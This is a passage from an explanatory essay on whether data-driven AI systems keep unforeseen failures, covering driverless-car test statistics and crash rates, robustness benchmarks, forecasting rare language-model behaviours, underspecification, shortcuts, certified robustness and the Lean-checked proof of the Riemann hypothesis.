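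Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This follows from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

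If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require nearly nine billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected along the way. Kalra and Paddock calculated that some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

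The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly speaking, changing the software creates a new system with no driving record. Similarly, miles driven in sunny cities cannot be counted as trials of driving in snow.

### Surprises that seldom repeat

Test driving also reveals faults that engineers can repair. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy, used two imaginary cars to show when this works. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing.

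| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after every repair | very many | 1.01 million |

Engineers can repair nearly all of Car A's faults. In Car B they find and repair about a thousand, but the car becomes only 1% safer. Another billion miles of driving would make it safer by about the same amount. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may not work if the tail is heavy. It recommends using the surprises seen so far to imagine whole classes of unusual situations.

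The numbers are invented, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". But a developer can find out which car is more realistic by counting how often each kind of surprise repeats, and can start before driving a billion miles. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in the test. With Car A, almost every kind appears several times, so the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero. With Car B, about 990 of the surprises are of a kind seen only once, so the estimate is 99%.

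The argument also assumes that each repair covers only one kind of surprise. A repair that makes a car slow down for any large unidentified object could cover thousands of kinds at once.

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, later called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of the problem. When a car cannot make sense of a scene, such as a disco ball in traffic, it can ask a person, who can interpret the scene without having seen one like it before. This works only if the car detects that something is wrong and enough people are free to answer.

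### Crash rates of driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes on streets other than freeways with those of human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 and summarised it in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates the IIHS found.

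| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Any reported injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small is uncertain, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about nine.

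The IIHS figures rest on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Because companies report even trivial contacts, its researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes a reasonable person would have told the police about. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where its vehicles had driven few miles. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, reports that the automated vehicles seldom struck another vehicle or contributed most to a crash. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because they do not publish their mileage.

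A crash rate includes the long tail, because it covers every kind of situation in proportion to how often it occurs. If rare situations made Waymo's cars crash as often as human drivers do, the cars' overall crash rate would be at least as high as that of human drivers. On the streets where Waymo operates, the tail has so far caused much less harm than ordinary human error. The crash rate reflects the cars' path-checking layer and remote helpers as well as what the cars learned from data.

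The record is less informative about the worst events. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. By the 3/n rule, a kind of disaster that has never happened in 271.3 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if driverless cars did all of that driving, there could be up to 35,000 such disasters a year. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, but a much larger fleet could reveal many failures that the current record does not include. The record also combines many versions of the software and comes from cities with little snow.

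### Rare concepts in training data

For models that learn from web pictures, researchers can count how often a concept occurs in the training data and compare the count with the model's accuracy. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 34 models and five training datasets. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

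accuracy ≈ α + β · log₁₀(number of examples).

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points, β. The pattern persisted after controlling for how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures. The models also did poorly on a new test of rare concepts.

This means that accuracy rises gradually with the number of training examples, so a model may still be bad at a concept that appears ten times in its training data. The formula also shows why a larger dataset of the same kind does not close the gap between common and rare concepts. Suppose one bird is a thousand times as common on the web as another, and β is 8 points. The model is then 24 points more accurate on the common bird. Collecting ten times as many web pictures gives the model ten times as many of each bird, so both scores rise by 8 points and the gap stays at 24 until the common bird's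 score nears 100%. A developer who collects pictures of only the rare bird gets the same 8-point gain for it with far fewer new pictures, but must first know that the model is weak on that bird.

### Ordinary distortions with large effects

A model's weak points are hard to guess by eye. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models on pictures altered in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, for 133 settings in total. None of the alterations adapts to the model. They include noise, fog, rotation and changes of resolution, all of which can happen by accident.

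On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, between 64% and 91% of mild image alterations, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. But a few did much more harm. Mild glass blur, which looks like a view through slightly frosted glass, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while a severe change in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. Each model's worst setting reduced accuracy by 26 to 34 points. The largest drops came from enlarging the picture or distorting its geometry.

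Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 alterations at their highest strength. Photographs rarely show scenes upside down, so this looks like a failure on a rare pose. Rarity explains the glass blur less well, since many other unusual distortions did no harm.

Larger models were not reliably safer. Qwen3-VL's worst drop was 26.3 points with 4 billion parameters and 29.4 with 30 billion. The benchmark gives every setting equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often users would encounter the bad ones. That may depend on a single design decision. For example, if an app enlarges every picture before passing it to the model, a distortion that is one of 133 settings on the benchmark would affect every picture.

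### Easy questions asked repeatedly

A model can also occasionally fail a question it usually answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions.

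The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Each could solve every family of related questions at least some of the time, so they lacked consistency rather than ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

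Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, four independent answers will all be right only 89% of the time. A user who relies on a model for hundreds of small tasks will therefore encounter failures that seem negligible in a single-try score.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. McDonald and colleagues found a similar limit with attacked images. The exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Still, the best models available in November 2026 made errors on questions where people would expect none.

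### Forecasting failures from small samples

A company may test a language model on a thousand questions and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures at the larger scale from tests in which none occurred. A model's answers to the same question vary, so the paper measures each question's elicitation probability p(x), the chance that an answer to question x shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A question that has produced only harmless answers may still have a p(x) of one in 10,000, a risk that a pass-or-fail result would not show.

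Most of the risk often comes from the questions with the highest p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests how these top values grow as the sample does. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

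Each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the original probability. Suppose the top 1% of questions begins at p = 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% at p = 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. A test of 1,000 questions is then enough to forecast that the worst question in 10,000 should have a p of about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^(−1.69), or 2%.

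Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated questions that asked how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, this fell to 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

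Many small risks can also add up without any one question standing out. If each of 500,000 questions has a p of only 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad answer is more than 99%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to forecast whether any of n future questions will exceed a chosen risk level τ:

P(at least one exceeds τ) = 1 − P(one question stays at or below τ)ⁿ.

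If one question in 100,000 exceeds the level, the chance that at least one of 100,000 questions does so is 63%.

These forecasts depend on conditions that often fail in the long tail. The test questions must come from the same distribution as the later ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their questions in response to the model. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which questions were in the test. They checked the forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a popular model handles billions of questions a day.

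A forecast can predict how often a known kind of failure will occur, which a direct search for failures does not show. But someone must first define the behaviour and write a test that detects it, so forecasting cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

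## The argument that systems built only from data keep unforeseen failures

A purely data-driven system gets its behaviour only from fitting examples, with no hand-written rules and no proof about what it will do. Critics argue that such a system will always have failures that nobody described in advance:

1. Training fixes a system's behaviour only near its training data.
2. The world and adversaries supply inputs far from that data.
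3. Nothing in the system marks where its competence ends.
4. Therefore, people discover some failures only when they happen.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, traces the argument to experiments in the 1990s in which small neural networks could generalise a little beyond their training examples but made systematic errors further away. His modern example is a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Philip Koopman explained that a driving system not trained on such pictures may have no idea what it is looking at, whereas a person would see that something big is in the road. Marcus makes the more general point in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* that complicated domains tend to have more outliers that nobody anticipated.

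Marcus wants systems to use abstract rules, such as "don't run into big things", which apply to a trailer in any position. The English past tense has such a rule. People have to learn "sang" and "went" one by one, but they can add "-ed" to a verb they have never heard, such as "outgorbachev". Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that scaling alone is not enough, and that the most promising path to trustworthy AI is to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and logic.

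Other researchers look for causes instead of rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that compare data from several environments and keep only the relationships that hold in all of them. If cows stand on grass in 95% of one country's photographs and 60% of another's, these methods discard grass as a sign of a cow but keep the cow's shape, because its link to cows is the same in both countries. The comparison works only if the misleading pattern varies between environments.

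### Behaviour that the training data leave open

Suppose a classifier gives each picture a "cow" score,

score = w₁ · (cow shape) + w₂ · (grass),

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other picture contains grass, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. For a cow on a beach the score is w₁, which could be anything. A million more cows on grass would leave w₁ open, but one cow on a beach would fix it at 1.

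D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures, and made 30 copies that differed only in their final training on ImageNet.

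| Average accuracy (standard deviation between copies, in points) | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

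Changing the seed affected ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated pictures about 20 times as much as its accuracy on ordinary ones. A developer who chose the copy with the best ordinary score would have learned almost nothing about which copy handled distortions best. But the seeds differed much less than the two networks did. BiT, which was larger and trained on more data, scored 36 points higher on pixelated pictures, so scale removed many failures even though it did not remove the underspecification.

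D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result with medical images. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a more extreme case in speech recognition. Six training runs differed by only 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used for training. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. Six runs are too few to show that the order usually reverses, but they show that models with nearly identical test scores can perform very differently on other data.

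These experiments support the first premise, although behaviour that the data don't determine isn't necessarily wrong, since w₁ might happen to be 1. The premise also understates the problem, because ordinary training doesn't reliably determine a network's behaviour even close to the data. Adversarial examples often differ from a training picture by no more than 8/255 per pixel value.

### Shortcuts in very large datasets

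A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. These marks reflected the doctors' judgement and may have contained information missing from the rest of the picture. If so, the most accurate model on that data would have to use them, whereas the cow classifier could ignore grass without losing accuracy on its training data. More pictures from the same clinics would only make the shortcut easier to learn.

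Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixel values. These traces tend to vary with the subject of the picture. For example, photographers often use longer lenses for football than for plots of land. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between compression settings and picture classes was weak in both versions of ImageNet the team tested, but stronger in the larger version (0.067) than in the standard one (0.047). Networks trained on the larger version were also more easily distracted by such traces.

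Those networks differed in other ways too, so Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled test. They recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of settings and varied how often each class received its own combination. As the link between class and settings grew stronger, the network relied more on compression traces, and when the link was strong, it did worse on ordinary pictures. It also became better at identifying the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated.

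Randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and converting some to grey during training made a network much less sensitive to both compression and camera traces. A developer can therefore weaken a whole family of shortcuts without listing each one, but someone must first suspect that the family exists.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match pictures with text for reliance on shortcuts. In one test, UrbanCars, the model classifies a car as a city type or a country type. Each picture combines one of these types with one of two backgrounds and one of two kinds of nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups. A model's score is its accuracy on the group it handles worst.

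Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on this test. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the last model was probably following the background or the object instead of the car. Across all the models, size correlated at 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, though they did better on UrbanCars about as often as they did worse.

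The amount of training data was a better predictor of the UrbanCars score, with a correlation of 0.41. Selection also mattered. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but the averages cover different model designs, which could explain part of it. Shortcuts survive in very large datasets, but more data and better selection both seem to weaken them.

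### Do large models generalise far from their data?

The main evidence against the first premise is that models trained on web pictures do well on many unusual test sets. For example, CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet. This looks like generalisation to inputs far from the training data, unless that data already contained sketches and paintings.

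In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that sketches, paintings and similar renditions made up at least 7.9% of a web dataset of 200 million pictures, or about 16 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP on 57 million web pictures, chosen to include only natural images. It did markedly worse on renditions, which means that much of CLIP's apparent generalisation had come from seeing pictures of the same style.

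This supports the premise, but it also means that more data can help. With a large and varied dataset, more inputs lie close to a training example, whether or not the model learns any abstract rule. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) confirms that training on more varied styles helps CLIP with new styles. New combinations of style and class remain harder, and adding sketches of some classes to the training data did not always help CLIP recognise sketches of other classes. If styles and classes combine freely, 50 styles and 1,000 classes give 50,000 combinations, so a dataset can cover every style and every class while missing most of the pairs.

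The second premise, that the world and adversaries supply inputs far from the data, is the least disputed. Heavy-tailed distributions keep producing new kinds of cases even after millions of observations, and attackers can create their own. But inputs don't have to be far from the data to cause trouble. Images with small pixel changes are close to it, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses and construction zones that the company already knew about.

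### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Taken literally, the third premise is false. A classifier outputs a probability with each answer, and a developer can make it abstain when the highest probability falls below a threshold. Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training pictures. But a detector that learned from data can also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

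D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies of their retina network by calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy. The copies were almost equally well calibrated on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a new camera type. A hospital that set a confidence threshold using the familiar cameras could not have known how well it would work on the new one.

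Improving the detection of unfamiliar inputs can make a system's confidence a worse guide to its errors on familiar ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) found this with some methods when it tested systems that recognise actions from video and sound, using footage from a separate collection as the unfamiliar input. An entirely different collection is probably easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a strange object in an ordinary street, so such tests may overstate how well detectors work on the road.

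Unfamiliar scenes are even harder to detect reliably when they are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 scenes, it will raise about 500 false alarms and one correct alarm. If each alarm stops the car or calls a remote helper, the detector is unusable. To get one false alarm for each correct one, the developer must cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% without missing many more unfamiliar scenes.

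An adversary makes the problem worse by searching for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's warning score low. Detectors can also miss natural changes. Slightly greyed digits defeated adversarially trained networks, although they were hardly any further from the training data by the researchers' distance measure. The third premise is therefore defensible if it claims only that no known detector reliably flags every input beyond a system's competence.

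### Some failures, or too many?

The argument's conclusion can be read as the weak claim that some unforeseen failures remain, or as the much stronger claim that nobody can make the failure rate acceptable.

Suppose training does not determine how a system behaves in 1,000 kinds of situation, and the system has an independent 99% chance of handling each kind correctly. Its chance of handling all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so some failures almost certainly remain. But if only one trip in 10,000 involves any of these situations, and they are about equally common, the expected failure rate is one trip in a million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and on what the alternative is.

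The alternative to a driverless car is a human driver, and Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas, despite the cars' unforeseen failures. People also misjudge situations they have never met, and conventional software can hide faults for years. Even Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs for errors, has had a bug that put the soundness of its checks in doubt, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. If unforeseen failures were enough to rule out a system, they would also rule out people and conventional software.

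The comparison has limits, because human errors are mostly independent. One driver's confusion about a dark traffic light does not spread to thousands of others, but identical cars can all react badly at the same time, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. A fleet could be safer on average than human drivers and still cause a kind of disaster that human drivers would not.

People can also find some failures before those failures cause harm. Most older methods for finding shortcuts start from a defined task on which a model does badly. *SPELUNKA* (2026) is meant to find unanticipated associations in vision-language models without such a task, and to give them understandable names. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, chosen because they are easy for people, regardless of how models performed. Current models still showed consistent weaknesses. Neither approach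 can guarantee that every failure has been found, but each leaves fewer for users to discover.

Forecasts based on the strong claim have a poor record. Marcus argued that outliers would make AI struggle with driverless cars and with high-level reasoning in unusual circumstances, and he predicted that the industry would collapse. Since then, driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

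Marcus can reply that these successes did not come from purely data-driven systems, since Waymo's cars have their path-checking layer and the proof relied on Lean. This is a fair point about what the argument covers, but it makes the argument harder to test. Almost every useful product contains some conventional code, so a critic could credit any success to that code and blame any failure on the network.

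The two claims become nearly equivalent when a system faces an adversary, because an attacker can use a single rare weakness again and again. The failure rate then depends on the attacker's knowledge and effort. No training method has yet made image classifiers reliably safe from such attacks, though no theorem rules one out.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate, or proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed, for classifiers of any design. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system adds random bell-curve noise to many copies, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, no change with an ℓ₂ length below

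R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "stop sign". The tester can then be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that label is at least 90%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

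This works because the noise makes nearby pictures harder to tell apart. Moving a picture by 0.64 shifts its noisy copies by 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. Even with the worst possible classifier, whose boundary would be flat and perpendicular to the shift, the share of copies labelled "stop sign" would fall only from 90% to 50%, so any smaller shift leaves "stop sign" in the majority.

The radius is small. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing each of the 150,528 values by 0.42/255, less than half a brightness step, produces a change with an ℓ₂ length of 0.64. If all 10,000 copies had received the same label, the radius would still be about 1.6, or roughly one brightness step per value. More noise could increase the radius, but would also make the pictures harder to classify.

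In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter classified noisy copies of each ImageNet test picture and certified correct answers for 49% of the pictures at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies first. These scores cannot be compared with the public leaderboard's robust accuracy at 4/255, because an attack that changes every value by 4/255 has an ℓ₂ length of about 6.

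The guarantee covers only the stated set. A sticker 20 pixels wide and 20 high that changes each value by 0.5 has an ℓ₂ length of about 17, so the certificate for the stop sign does not apply to it. The certificate also does not apply to a rotated sign or to one half hidden by a branch. Even within the set, a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, so a system that calls a stop sign a speed limit sign may have a valid certificate for that wrong answer.

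### Formal verification of a network

Formal verification calculates what a network can output instead of sampling its outputs. In the simplest method, a program replaces each input with a range and follows the ranges through the network. If input a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and input b between 0.1 and 0.3, then h = 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the network outputs "stop sign" whenever h is positive, this proves that no change within the input ranges alters the output.

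The ranges can be too wide. Suppose the next step subtracts 2a from h. The true result is −b, which is always negative, but subtracting the two ranges gives −0.7 to 0.3, because the method treats h and 2a as independent. The program therefore cannot prove that the result is negative. It can split the input ranges into smaller ones and try again, but in a large network the number of ranges may grow exponentially.

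Both kinds of certificate apply to one picture at a time, so a developer needs a new one for every picture the system processes. A high certified score on test pictures may not predict how often new pictures can be certified. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in their random seed. On MNIST, a network's certified score on one test set predicted its score on another well. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation for the best-scoring seeds was as low as 31.1%. Choosing the seed with the best certified score can therefore mean choosing one that scored well by chance.

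### Combining learning with rules

A rule can cover situations that no training picture shows, but only if the system can tell when the rule applies. The rule "Don't run into big things" won't keep a car from hitting an overturned trailer if the car relies on a neural network to recognise big things and the network misses the trailer. Philosophers call the task of connecting symbols to things in the world the symbol grounding problem.

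Lidar offers a partial solution because it measures distance without first identifying the object. A car that stops for any large solid surface in its path can avoid hitting a trailer in any position. But lidar also picks up spray and steam, so engineers have to decide how strong a signal must be to count as a solid object. If they set the threshold too low, the car brakes for steam, and if they set it too high, the car may miss a real obstacle.

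Rules can also be incomplete. Waymo's cars have a separate checking layer but sometimes start moving too early beside school buses, so adding rules can still leave unforeseen failures. The advantage of a rule is that engineers can read it, test it and sometimes prove things about it.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as evidence for hybrids of language models and symbolic rules. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which Marcus describes as classical symbolic AI. Marcus concludes that Claude Code improved because of this combination and not because of scaling, but also calls such hybrids only a starting point. The code shows that Anthropic built rules around the model, but not how much of the improvement those rules produced. Measuring that would require testing the same code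 with a weaker model.

Other researchers are sceptical of hybrids. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic techniques "incompatible" with how such networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning, said that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part "is probably a mistake". Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that can use more computation have tended to overtake methods built on human knowledge. That lesson concerns capability, though, and a less capable system may still be preferable if engineers can check its behaviour.

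### Mathematics has an exact checker

In mathematics, a neural network can propose an answer and a separate program can check it exactly. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean does this checking by computer and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

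On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

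Lean rejects an invalid step whether the model made it because of a gap in its training data, a misleading shortcut or an attempt to cheat. Mathematicians can therefore use a very unreliable model. If it finds a valid proof once in 1,000 independent attempts, 10,000 attempts have a better than 99.99% chance of producing at least one. Self-driving cars cannot use this method, because a car cannot discard a failed attempt at a junction.

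Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of a short statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem. The gap between the formal statement and its intended meaning was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the statement carefully.

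Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but hard to achieve elsewhere. In vision, for example, formally verifying a stop-sign detector would require a definition of exactly which possible pictures contain a stop sign. The definition would have to include faded, bent and snow-covered signs, and specify whether a sign reflected in a shop window counts. Nobody has written such a definition, which is why developers train networks on examples.

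Engineers can check a self-driving car's neural network in several ways, but each check is partial. People can label pictures, but too slowly to help a moving car, and they sometimes disagree. A second neural network is fast enough, but may make the same mistakes as the first. Engineers can also state some conditions on the car's behaviour exactly, such as the distance its planned path must keep from every solid object its sensors detect. Checking that distance can prevent a collision even if the network has misidentified the object, but it does not reveal that the car has missed a stop sign at an empty junction.

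A map of known stop signs could catch that error and would help the car ignore a stop sign printed on someone's T-shirt. But a car that relied only on the map would also ignore a real sign that a road worker holds up for an afternoon.
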